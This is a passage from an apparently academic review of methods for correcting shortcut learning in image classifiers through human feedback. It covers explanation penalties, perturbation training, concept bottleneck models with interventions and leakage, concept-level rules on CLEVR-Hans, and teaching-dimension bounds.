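### Skin lesions with coloured patches

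ISIC19, the skin-lesion dataset in the 2022 benchmark, contains a real shortcut. The network has to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones, and some of the benign images show a coloured patch next to the lesion. Friedrich and colleagues used VGG16, an image network pretrained on a large general collection, and masked the patches. For the main test, they removed the benign images with patches so that a network would gain nothing by relying on the patch.

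With the Grad-CAM penalty, the Grad-CAM score fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, the gradient score from 33.2% to 11.9%, and the LIME score from 63.6% to 34.7%, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. None of the other five methods raised accuracy either, and the influence penalty lowered it to 80.3%.

A second test in Friedrich and colleagues' supplement makes it hard to accept their view that the lower scores are evidence that the corrections work even where accuracy doesn't show it. They compared accuracy on two test sets with the same malignant images, where the benign images had patches in one set but not in the other. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% with patches and 88.4% without, a gap of 4.6 points. With the Grad-CAM penalty the gap was only slightly smaller, at 3.9 points, although the patch had almost vanished from the Grad-CAM maps. With the gradient penalty the gap grew to 6.1 points, although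 the gradient score had halved.

The gap may partly reflect something other than reliance on the patch. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that the patched images are also easier to classify because of their smaller scale. But the images were the same before and after correction, so the gap should have shrunk if the network had stopped using the patch.

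The networks may also have exchanged one shortcut for another. After training with the gradient penalty on patches, the maps highlighted dark corners in some of the images that the researchers had not known about. This is useful for finding faults, but it also means that the first round of masks was not enough. Someone would have to mark the corners as well, and then any further shortcuts that appeared.

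### Half a mask, and a mask in the wrong place

People draw masks carelessly, so Friedrich and colleagues also simulated poor feedback on the decoy images. An *incomplete* mask covered half of the square. An *arbitrary* mask was a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, where there was neither a square nor part of the digit. Arbitrary masks contain no useful information, so they should leave accuracy about where it was. These are the changes in test accuracy on digits, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrected network:

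| Method | Correct mask | Incomplete mask | Arbitrary mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 |
| Influence penalty | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

For most methods, a mask covering half of the square worked nearly as well as one covering all of it. This could save annotators time, but it is surprising, because the unmarked half has the same shade of grey as the marked half and predicts the digit just as well. The penalties must have suppressed more than the masks specified, perhaps because a convolutional network applies the same filters to both halves. Counterexamples don't have this advantage, because each altered copy still contains half of the original square, and the network can keep using its shade to predict the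 digit.

On digits, CDEP gained almost as much from masks in the wrong place as from correct ones. On clothing, it gained 12.2 points from arbitrary masks and 18.4 from correct ones. Arbitrary masks probably help because CDEP's penalty, which had a weight of 1,000,000 on both data sets, discourages reliance on simple features wherever the mask is. The person who drew the correct masks therefore contributed almost nothing to the result on digits. Without the arbitrary masks as a control, that person would have appeared to contribute 18 points. Studies of human feedback rarely include such a control, but they need one to support a claim about saved effort.

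With the influence penalty, arbitrary masks lowered accuracy on clothing by 37 points. Friedrich and colleagues think training collapsed into guessing.

### Flat at every training point

A model can keep using a shortcut even when the explanation of each training image is perfectly faithful. A gradient penalty flattens the model's output only at the training images and does not constrain it between them.

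The decoy digits provide a simple example. The square's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so the training images contain only ten shades. Let s = (255 − shade)/25, which is equal to the digit on every training image, and suppose the network computes

g(s) = s − sin(2πs) / 2π

The sine is zero at every whole number, so g(s) = s there and the network gets the digit directly from the square. The slope of g is 1 − cos(2πs), which is also zero at every whole number, and so at each of the ten shades. A network that computed g would therefore incur no gradient penalty, and its gradient map would show no influence from the square, although the square alone determined its answer.

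Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a neat staircase, and the recovered accuracy on the decoy digits suggests that it didn't. But Heo and colleagues showed that milder versions do occur. They trained a small network to classify points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter, and penalized the vertical gradient. The boundary between the classes was vertical at each training point, as required, but curved in between. It became straight only when they also strongly penalized large weights, which makes the whole function smoother.

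Two theorems address this for a learner that draws its function from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. The learner has two input features, and the second is irrelevant.

The first theorem concerns the gradient penalty. Even if the slope in the irrelevant direction is zero at every training point, moving the irrelevant feature can still change the prediction by at least an amount proportional to the size of the move and to how quickly the functions tend to vary. This bound is small only if the learner is restricted to very smooth functions. In a neural network, a penalty on the weights smooths the function in every direction, so it also makes the network less responsive to the features it should use.

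The second theorem, which concerns training on altered inputs, limits how much changes in the irrelevant feature can alter the prediction. The limit is proportional to the largest distance, along that feature, between any possible input and the nearest input on which training has made the error small. This distance measures how much the training has left uncovered. If training covers the whole range of the irrelevant feature, the limit is zero and no extra smoothing is necessary.

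Both proofs are about Gaussian processes with two features, so they apply to image networks only by analogy. The hard part of the second is achieving the coverage, which it leaves to the training procedure.

### Training on altered shortcuts

Heo and colleagues therefore used the mask to say which pixels may change without changing the label. Their training minimizes

ℓ(f(x), y) + γ · max over |ε| ≤ κ of ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

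The first term is the usual loss on the image x with the label y. The second, weighted by γ, is the loss on the worst version of x that can result from changing each marked pixel by at most κ. Nobody can compute that worst version exactly for a large network, so they tried three approximations, much like those Ghitu and colleagues later used. One averages the loss over random changes, which amounts to making fresh counterexamples throughout training. Another uses the gradient to search for a damaging change. The third uses a guaranteed upper limit on the loss, which works well only for small networks.

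Training with random changes to the irrelevant features works less well when there are many of them. Heo and colleagues worked out a case with D irrelevant features that all equal the correct answer in the training data, and one relevant feature that equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. After this training, a linear model gives the relevant feature the weight K/(D + K). If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature, 0.5 with ten and about 0.01 with a thousand. The random changes cancel out when many irrelevant features are averaged, so the average remains a good guide to the answer. A gradient penalty doesn't depend on sampling the right changes, so the two methods might compensate for each other's weaknesses.

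The experiments mostly confirm this. One used a harder version of the decoy digits, in which half of the image reveals the label and the two halves swap places at random. The others used the sugar beet leaves, with the background of the test images replaced by an average colour, and the skin lesions. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
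| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Searched changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Guaranteed limit | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Gradient penalty and searched changes | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Gradient penalty and guaranteed limit | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On the digits, where half the image is irrelevant, the combinations did far better than either method alone. On the leaves and lesions, they added at most a few points, and on the leaves the searched changes did slightly better without the gradient penalty. All the corrected networks used the same masks, so the improvement over the gradient penalty required no extra marking. But for the digits, the researchers chose their settings on validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the label, so counting only the masks again leaves out some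 of the labels used.

Heo and colleagues also measured the gradients on the digits. The typical gradient in the marked half was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with training that had a guaranteed limit. Despite this near-zero gradient, the penalized network's average accuracy was 72.5%. The penalty had also made the network less sensitive to the digit. Relative to the rest of the image, the gradient in the marked half was larger with the penalty (0.26) than with the guaranteed limit (0.05).

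The results for skin lesions are less convincing than they look in the table. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. A network that had only become more likely to call a lesion benign would show the same pattern. With the gradient penalty and searched changes together, accuracy was 69.6% on benign lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers, which is still a loss of about nine points on cancers.

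The neighbourhood penalty of Ghitu and colleagues combines the two ideas. It limits how far the output can change near a training image, which rules out a staircase with steps inside that range. In their experiments on skin lesions, the version that samples random changes reached 78.2% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 70.9% for the combination of gradient penalty and guaranteed limit. Average accuracy also rose, from 82.0% without masks to 87.3%, so this gain, unlike the earlier ones, can't come only from trading accuracy in one group for accuracy in another. They also found that the ordinary gradient penalty had made the network insensitive to both the marked and the unmarked parts of these images.

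### Checking a correction by other means

The easiest safeguard, which requires no further annotation, is to keep some explanation methods out of training and use them only for inspection, as Ferreira and colleagues did. But a held-out method is useful only if it tracks what the network depends on, and researchers can test this by planting shortcuts of different strengths. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports such a test for methods that attribute predictions to concepts. As a network relies more on the planted shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls, and the attribution to real concepts should fall too. For the paper's own method, the correlation between accuracy and attribution was 0.85 on one data set and 0.82 on another. None of the three variants of a competing method consistently tracked the network's reliance on the shortcut across both data sets.

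Comparing a network with others can also help interpret its score. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their importance across a whole data set. It then compares the tested network's ranking with those of two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. This comparison provides the kind of baseline that the LIME scores on decoy digits lacked, but it requires labels for the attribute and enough data to form a balanced set.

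Changing the shortcut and checking whether the model's answer changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag, requires no explanation method. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) puts a coloured patch on some of the dogs in the training set and later puts the same patch on test images of ships. If the network then misclassifies the ships, it is using the patch. Every altered ship keeps its label, so one person can set up this test for thousands of images, but they have to know what to alter.

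Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, tested whether networks relied on the right feature, rather than whether they relied on a wrong one. They trained networks on simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, and cats, which have round heads. The test images showed only a triangle or a circle. With 100 training drawings, networks trained on labels alone were right 62.3% of the time, and networks trained with a gradient penalty were right 60.6% of the time. Tao and Shokri's own method reached 81.3%. It alternates between ordinary training and a step that makes the network's internal features for the whole drawing resemble those for the marked part alone.

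In that experiment, labels alone gave 76.4% with 500 drawings and 84.6% with 1,000. So 100 drawings with both a label and a mark gave a better result than 500 with only a label. By this rough comparison, each mark helped as much as at least four extra labels. The program that made the drawings also supplied the marks, which pointed directly at the curve or corner that defines the class. A person marking a photograph could seldom be so precise.

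The choice of examples can mislead a person even when every explanation is accurate. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call this *narrative bias*. In their example, 100 red points form 25 small clusters among 941 blue points. A classifier trained on about ten points has found a few red clusters and confidently labels everything else blue. Active learning selects the points the classifier is uncertain about, which lie around the clusters it has already found. Its predictions and explanations there soon become good, and a person who sees only those examples will think it works everywhere.

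Their remedy is a global explanation, which summarizes the classifier's behaviour over all the data. The program divides the data into ten groups and shows a typical member of each with its predicted label. The person looks for a group where the classifier goes wrong and supplies an example from it. In tests with simulated users, this method found the missing clusters and produced a better classifier than active learning did with the same number of labelled examples. The advantage remained when the users were less reliable at finding the worst group, unless they chose entirely at random.

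The simulated users knew which points the classifier had misclassified, but a real person would have to work this out from the summary, which is only an approximation and may hide small errors within a group. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that global explanations take more mental effort than explanations of single predictions, and suggest showing them only from time to time. Their experiment measured the number of labelled examples, so it doesn't show whether the time saved on labelling exceeds the time spent reading summaries and searching for a good example.

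## Correcting named concepts in knee x-rays and bird photographs

Attribution maps may not match the model because a separate method produces them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies models that don't need a separate method. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of named concepts, such as the size of a bone spur on a knee x-ray, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. A person can look at the predicted values, replace a wrong one and have the model recompute the answer, which the paper calls an *intervention*. An intervention changes the answer for one image but not the model itself.

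### Three ways to train the model

The model has two parts. The first, g, turns an image x into k concept values, and the second, f, turns those values into an answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training requires images with both the right answer y and the right concept values c. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes, in which the sums run over the training images:

- *Independent* training fits the parts separately. It chooses g to minimize Σ L_C(g(x), c), the error in the concepts, and f to minimize Σ L_Y(f(c), y), the error in the answer when f receives the true concepts.
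- *Sequential* training fits g in the same way and then chooses f to minimize Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y). Here f receives predicted concepts, so it can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimizing Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count. When λ is close to zero, the joint model is an ordinary network that can use its k middle values for anything. When λ is very large, the joint model approaches the sequential model.

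Koh and colleagues tried the schemes on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts that describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The x-ray column gives the root mean square error, in steps of the grading scale:

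| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as extra outputs | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The network in the last row predicts the concepts alongside the answer instead of computing the answer from them. It did best on birds, so the concept labels contained useful information, but computing the answer from only 112 attributes lost more than the labels added. A person can't correct this network by changing a concept, because the answer doesn't depend on the concept outputs.

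### What the concept labels cost

On the x-rays, the sequential bottleneck matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training images. But it needs 11 annotations per image (one grade and ten concept values), while the ordinary network needs only the grade, so the bottleneck still required about 2.75 times as many annotations in total.

The way the x-rays were read makes the comparison somewhat closer. Two radiologists graded each x-ray. Two also judged the narrowing of the joint space, which accounts for two of the ten concepts, and one radiologist judged the other eight. The bottleneck therefore needs 14 readings per image instead of 2, so training it on a quarter of the images takes 1.75 times the work of grading all of them. But radiologists skipped those eight concepts for patients whose knees never reached a certain grade, and the researchers filled in zeros. If a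 share p of the x-rays needed the eight readings, the ratio is 0.75 + p, and the work is equal when p is 25%. The true share was probably higher, since the study recruited people who had arthritis or were at high risk of it.

These results don't measure how long annotation takes. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor who is already looking at an x-ray may need little extra time to record more about it, while another x-ray means another procedure for a patient. Concept labels can therefore be worth collecting when images are scarce, even if they increase the number of annotations. Some of the labeling work will be wasted, though. The radiologists had assessed 18 concepts, and Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were almost always absent because including them made the grading worse.

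Bottlenecks brought no comparable gain on the bird photographs. The ordinary network and the joint bottleneck outperformed the other two bottlenecks at every training set size, and the joint model was only slightly better than the ordinary network when there was little training data. Based on an analysis of a simple linear case, Koh and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck helps most when the concepts are few and less noisy than the answer.

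The bird attributes were noisy. Crowdworkers without expertise in birds had judged 312 attributes for each photograph, about 3.7 million values in total, and disagreed on points such as whether a belly was red or reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same values, so a photograph's species label determines its attributes. They kept 112 attributes, which for 200 species makes a table of 22,400 entries. Someone could in principle compile this table once from a field guide, and each further training photograph would then need only its species label.

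Such a table can also protect against a shortcut. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and placed each species on its own kind of background in training, such as a forest path, then reassigned the backgrounds in the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks. Black wings, for example, occur in many species and so appear against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor guide to any single attribute. The bottlenecks reduced the error without anyone having to identify the background as a problem or mask it out. But the joint bottleneck's error was still more than twice its error on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help, because a background that predicts an attribute as well as it predicts the species would mislead both kinds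 of model.

### Why not correct the grade?

To simulate a radiologist's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the recorded values, starting with those whose correction had improved grading most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck had a slightly higher error than the others before any correction, but the lowest once all ten concepts were replaced. This makes sense because its second part was trained on true concepts, while the others were trained on predicted ones.

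But a radiologist could also have corrected the grade, which takes one annotation instead of two and, by the study's own standard, leaves no error on that image. It is also doubtful that correcting concepts saves effort, because radiologists use them to decide the grade. Someone who has judged the spurs and the joint space has done much of the grading. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would require studies with people.

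Correcting a concept makes more sense when the concept is easier to judge than the answer. Many people can see that a wing is black without being able to tell which of 200 species the bird is. In the bird experiment, a simulated person supplied all the values for one property at a time, such as wing colour. This improved accuracy substantially, but only after several properties had been supplied, partly because the software chose them at random and many were irrelevant to the bird. The result is also optimistic, because the simulated answers came from the table for the correct species. They therefore contained none of the mistakes that real people make about concepts, and each one helped to narrow down the species, though the software did leave out parts of the bird that were not visible.

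Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to improve the choice of which concepts a person checks. They approximated the second part of the bottleneck with a sum of shallow decision trees, each combining at most three yes-or-no concepts. For a given image, the program finds the combinations whose contributions differ most between the possible answers, and a person checks those first. On the birds with reassigned backgrounds, seven interventions on the tree model gave the same accuracy as 30 on a linear model, but one intervention can cover three concepts, so seven may require checking up to 21.

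Before any intervention, the trees classified 47.9% of these birds correctly, compared with 51.8% for the linear model, but they moved ahead after a single intervention. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the trees accepting a plain yes or no as a correction, while the linear model needs an artificially high or low score in place of the predicted one. The ranking also helped when they applied it to the linear model, so choosing good questions saves effort with either model.

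### Using a correction more than once

A concept correction could also save effort if it could be reused on other images. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) added a memory that stores corrections for reuse. When a person corrects the concepts for an image, the program saves the corrected values with the network's internal encoding of the image, a list of numbers from just before the concept layer. For each new image, it finds the nearest stored encoding. If the distance is below a threshold, it substitutes the stored concept values and recomputes the answer. Otherwise the model makes its usual prediction.

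Steinmann and colleagues simulated the corrections and compared the memory with further training on the same corrected images. In both digit tasks, the concept is the digit and the answer is whether it is odd or even.

| Task | No reuse | Memory | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, with one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
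| Digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The bird result shows only a narrow kind of carry-over, because the simulated person corrected the original test photographs and the program then reused the corrections on blurred, recoloured or otherwise damaged copies of them. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of stored corrections, as one would expect if each correction helped mainly with copies of the photograph it was made on. The digit tasks are more convincing, because the test images were new and a quarter of the corrections was enough for an improvement. For the task with misleading colours, however, Steinmann and colleagues assumed that some of the corrected images lacked the colour pattern.

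Further training did better than the memory in two of the three tasks, but the memory needs no retraining, and a person can delete a correction that turns out to be wrong. The experiment did not include a version that stores corrected answers instead of corrected concepts. For a damaged copy of a bird photograph, storing the species name would have fixed the answer with one annotation instead of up to 112. The results therefore show that corrections can carry over, but not that concept corrections carry over better than labels.

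The memory can also select images for a person to check by flagging those that resemble earlier mistakes. When the simulated person corrected the flagged birds, accuracy rose by 75.5% of the greatest possible improvement, compared with 70.1% when flagging birds on which the model was unsure and 34.3% when flagging at random. The memory's advantage in detecting mistakes was larger when each species had its own coloured patch in the training photographs. Uncertainty was also a poor guide to which images needed correction in the experiment by Satriani and colleagues. Correcting only about ten of the 28 groups of attributes gave 60% of the greatest improvement.

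### Information hidden in a concept's value

Interventions work only if the second part of the model responds to a concept's value in the way its name suggests. Sometimes it doesn't. Suppose a model has to count two signs of arthritis, a bone spur and a narrowed joint, so that the right grade is 0, 1 or 2. Its only named concept is the spur, which it predicts as a probability. In training, it could learn these values:

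| Spur | Narrowed joint | Predicted spur | Grade from prediction | Grade from true spur value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, every spur prediction and every grade is right. But the exact probability also encodes whether the joint is narrowed. When a radiologist confirms the spur in the second knee by changing 0.80 to 1, the new value is close to 0.99, and the grade changes from 1, which was right, to 2. Supplying the true value for all four knees lowers grading accuracy from 100% to 50%.

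This is *concept leakage*, information in the predicted concept values beyond what the concepts' names say. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it for a single concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept and c is its true value. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. If the four knees are equally common, H(y) is 1.5 bits. I is 1.5 bits for the predicted value, which fully determines the grade, and 0.5 bits for the true value. The score is therefore (1.5 − 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.67.

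Koh and colleagues had run into the same problem. They trained a joint model on the x-rays with λ = 0.01, which put little weight on matching the named concepts, and its error rose slightly when they supplied the true ones. Parisini and colleagues found a more extreme case in artificial pictures of simple shapes. Two joint models, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, both predicted the concepts and the answers with an accuracy of 1.000, but only the first responded well to correction. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, the first model did as well as a final part trained on true concepts, while the second fell 67.4 percentage points short of that standard.

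Leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to tell odd digits from even ones with only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was then "no" for every image, which could support only guessing, but the model was right 69% of the time. How strongly an image resembles a 4 is still evidence of which other digit it is. In another experiment, the answer depended on three concepts, but the model had only two of them. Its AUC was 0.999, while a network given the true values of those two concepts reached only 0.875. Adding an unnamed value to the bottleneck to hold the missing concept did not stop the leakage.

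### Fixes, and what they do to corrections

The simplest fix is to round each predicted concept to yes or no. In the arthritis example, 0.80 and 0.99 both become 1, which removes the information about the joint that the difference carried. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports an experiment on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. A model with unrounded concepts still scored high, while rounding brought accuracy down to about 50%, as expected for irrelevant concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a larger set of yes-or-no concepts can still encode a good deal about an image.

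Rounding also removes information that the model may need. If the spur is the only named concept, a model that uses only the spur's true value can grade at most two of the four knees correctly. Parisini and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when raising λ. Leakage fell but never reached zero, and when λ was above about 10, the models often learned the main task poorly.

Other designs therefore deliberately let extra information reach the answer. Some add a side channel, a path from the image to the answer that bypasses the concepts. This restores accuracy, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that it makes corrections less effective, since the answer can depend on the side channel instead of the concepts. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, which leaves more room for other information.

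*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores of 0.098 for an embedding model, 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based design. The energy-based design scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from the concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't guarantee that correcting a concept will have the right effect.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because people can rarely name every concept that matters. Its proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the model's answer after all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. This teaches the second part of the model to combine correct concepts with the extra information. The true values are already in the training set, so the remedy requires no further human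 work.

With only 22 bird attributes, a model with a large side channel and this extra term identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck. Corrections had little effect on the same design without the extra term. When the term was included, accuracy rose as the simulated person corrected more attributes, and after several corrections it exceeded the independent bottleneck's accuracy with all 22 attributes correct.

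But the extra term covers only the case where people correct every concept, which they will rarely do. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained similar models on sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 helped on average. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before any correction. A second penalty, applied whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss, reduced this to 51.4%.

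Most of these setbacks were small. The worst rise in loss along the way averaged 0.0054 before the second penalty and 0.0004 after it, and accuracy stayed close to 78%. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm has no upper limit in principle, even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage. The problem was worse when the named attributes explained less of the answer. A radiologist may have time to correct only two concepts out of ten, and a test that supplies all the true concepts at once doesn't show whether those two corrections will help.

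### Correcting which concepts the model uses

A model can also get every concept right and still rely on the wrong ones. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) studies this with CLEVR-Hans, a data set of computer-drawn scenes with several objects, where the class depends on which objects are present. In the version with three classes, every scene in the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test images. In the second class, a small sphere is always metal in training but can be rubber in the test images. The third class has no such shortcut.

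A mask doesn't help much here, because the cube and its colour occupy the same pixels. Stammer and colleagues therefore used a two-stage model. The first stage lists the objects in a scene with their shape, size, colour and material, and the second computes the class from that list. An attribution method scores how much each entry in the list influences the answer, so a person can object to "grey" without objecting to "cube". Training then penalizes the difference between these scores and the person's correction, much as earlier methods did with pixels.

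For comparison, they gave an ordinary image network simulated masks that marked the relevant objects. The two-stage model received the true rule for each class. These are the accuracies on test images, where the shortcuts no longer hold:

| Model | Correction | 3 classes | 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | None | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network | Masks on relevant objects | 70.8% | 89.3% |
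| Two-stage model | None | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Two-stage model | Class rules | 91.3% | 95.0% |

With three classes, the masks barely helped, while the rules added nearly ten points. With seven classes, the masks added 4.8 points and the rules 4.0, so the advantage of concept feedback depends on the kind of shortcut. The seven-class data set has four classes with shortcuts, and some of its rules concern the positions of objects, which a mask can convey.

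Three rules replace masks on 9,000 training images, which looks like far less work. But someone who can state the complete rule for each class could write a short program that applies it to the list of objects, without training the second stage. The first stage also needed training scenes in which every object was labeled with its attributes. The drawing program produced those labels automatically, but for photographs, people or another model would have to supply them.

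Stammer and colleagues also tried a more realistic correction, a single instruction never to use the colour grey. A person can give this instruction after noticing one fault, without knowing the right rule for any class. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%. Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so the average for the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Detecting that fall required labelled test scenes from every class. The model may have begun to assign too many scenes to the first class, or it may have relied more on the metal sphere once it could no longer use grey. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

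## How many corrections a learner needs: proved bounds

An instruction never to use grey applies to every scene in a data set, while a label applies to only one. Learning theorists have worked out how large this advantage can be for learners much simpler than a neural network. Most of these theorems cover the worst case, so they show what a kind of feedback can guarantee, which may be far from what it usually achieves.

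### What a good teacher can do with labels alone

Suppose the right label depends on exactly one of n yes-or-no features, and the learner has to find out which. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, ask how many labelled examples a teacher who already knows the rule would need. They call a list of labelled examples a *teaching sequence* for a rule if no other rule in the class fits the whole list. The *teaching dimension* of a class C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the rule that is hardest to teach:

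TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (min over teaching sequences T for c of |T|)

The sequence of examples must work for any learner that chooses a rule consistent with them. Otherwise, the teacher and the learner could agree in advance that the fifth picture stands for the fifth rule, and one example would always be enough.

If the teacher can build examples freely, the one-feature class has a teaching dimension of 1. The teacher shows a case in which only the right feature is present and labels it "yes". Every other one-feature rule would label it "no", so only the correct rule remains.

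A learner that chooses its own examples can't do this, because it doesn't know which feature to single out. Its best strategy is to ask about a case in which half of the remaining candidates are present. Each answer then eliminates half of them, so the learner needs about log₂ n labels, or ten for 1,024 features. Randomly drawn examples are nearly as good if each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. After 17 random labels, the chance that any wrong feature still fits them all is below 1%.

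The teacher could also name the feature. That takes one correction, but picking one feature out of 1,024 conveys as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. Concept feedback reduces the number of corrections here because each one conveys more information, and it reduces the time only if the teacher can think of the feature faster than they can answer ten questions.

If two features agree in every example in a fixed pool, no number of labels can show the learner which one to use, but naming the right feature can. This was true of the "colors" task and the x-rays in which every collapsed lung came with a drain. So for the same rule, the advantage of naming a feature can be zero, tenfold or unlimited, depending on who picks the examples and from what pool.

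Goldman and Kearns constructed a class in which missing examples can greatly increase the number of labels a teacher needs. It contains n rules and two sets of examples. Each example in the first set is positive under exactly one rule, so a single positive label identifies that rule. The second set has only log₂ n examples, whose labels give the rule's number in binary. With 1,024 rules, a teacher needs one label if the first set is available, but ten if only the second set is.

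Even a perfect teacher may need many labels. In another of their classes, one rule labels every example positive, and each of the other rules makes a single exception. To teach the rule without exceptions, the teacher has to label every example, because each label excludes only one alternative. This would take 10,000 labels for 10,000 x-rays, although a person could just say that there are no exceptions. If that rule were removed from the class, the teaching dimension would drop to 1.

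### Paying for features as well as labels

The teaching dimension counts only labels. Meek, Simard and Zhu (2016), in *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels*, count both the features a person teaches and the labels the learner then needs. They also restrict the teacher to a finite pool of real objects, because someone teaching document classification can't produce a document that contains half a word.

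In one of their examples, the pool has nine objects and the learner uses the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each object the label of the most similar labelled one. The labels are those that a perfect teacher would choose:

| Features taught | Labels needed | Features and labels together |
|---|---|---|
| One useful feature | 3 | 4 |
| The same, plus an unhelpful one | 7 | 9 |
| The same, plus a helpful one | 2 | 4 |

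The unhelpful feature more than doubles the number of labels because it places objects of the same class far apart, so the teacher has to label more of them. In larger pools, the number of extra labels can grow in proportion to the number of objects. The helpful second feature reduces the number of labels by one but adds one feature, so the total stays the same. Removing a bad feature is closer to what a mask does. In the table, telling the learner to ignore the unhelpful feature would replace four labels.

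A linear learner, which adds up weighted features, is much less vulnerable. Meek and colleagues prove that if a linear rule over a given set of features can classify the pool correctly, a perfect teacher needs at most one more label than there are features. Ten features require at most 11 labels, or 21 annotations counting the features themselves, and an unnecessary eleventh feature would raise the label limit by one.

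A person can also teach cautiously, adding a feature only after the learner has failed to fit a labelled example. This doubles the limit on the number of labels a linear learner needs, from 11 to 22 with ten features. The caution doesn't help a perfect teacher, but it might help someone who tends to suggest useless features or who needs to see an error before thinking of a good one. But a cautious teacher can't add a feature once the existing ones are sufficient, even if it would save many labels.

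All these totals depend on which features a person can teach. If the right rule were available as a feature, one feature and two labels would complete the training. Meek and colleagues therefore assume a fixed set of teachable features and treat each as taking the same effort to teach, although explaining "has stripes" is quicker than explaining "shows early arthritis".

### Correcting an error with a distinguishing feature

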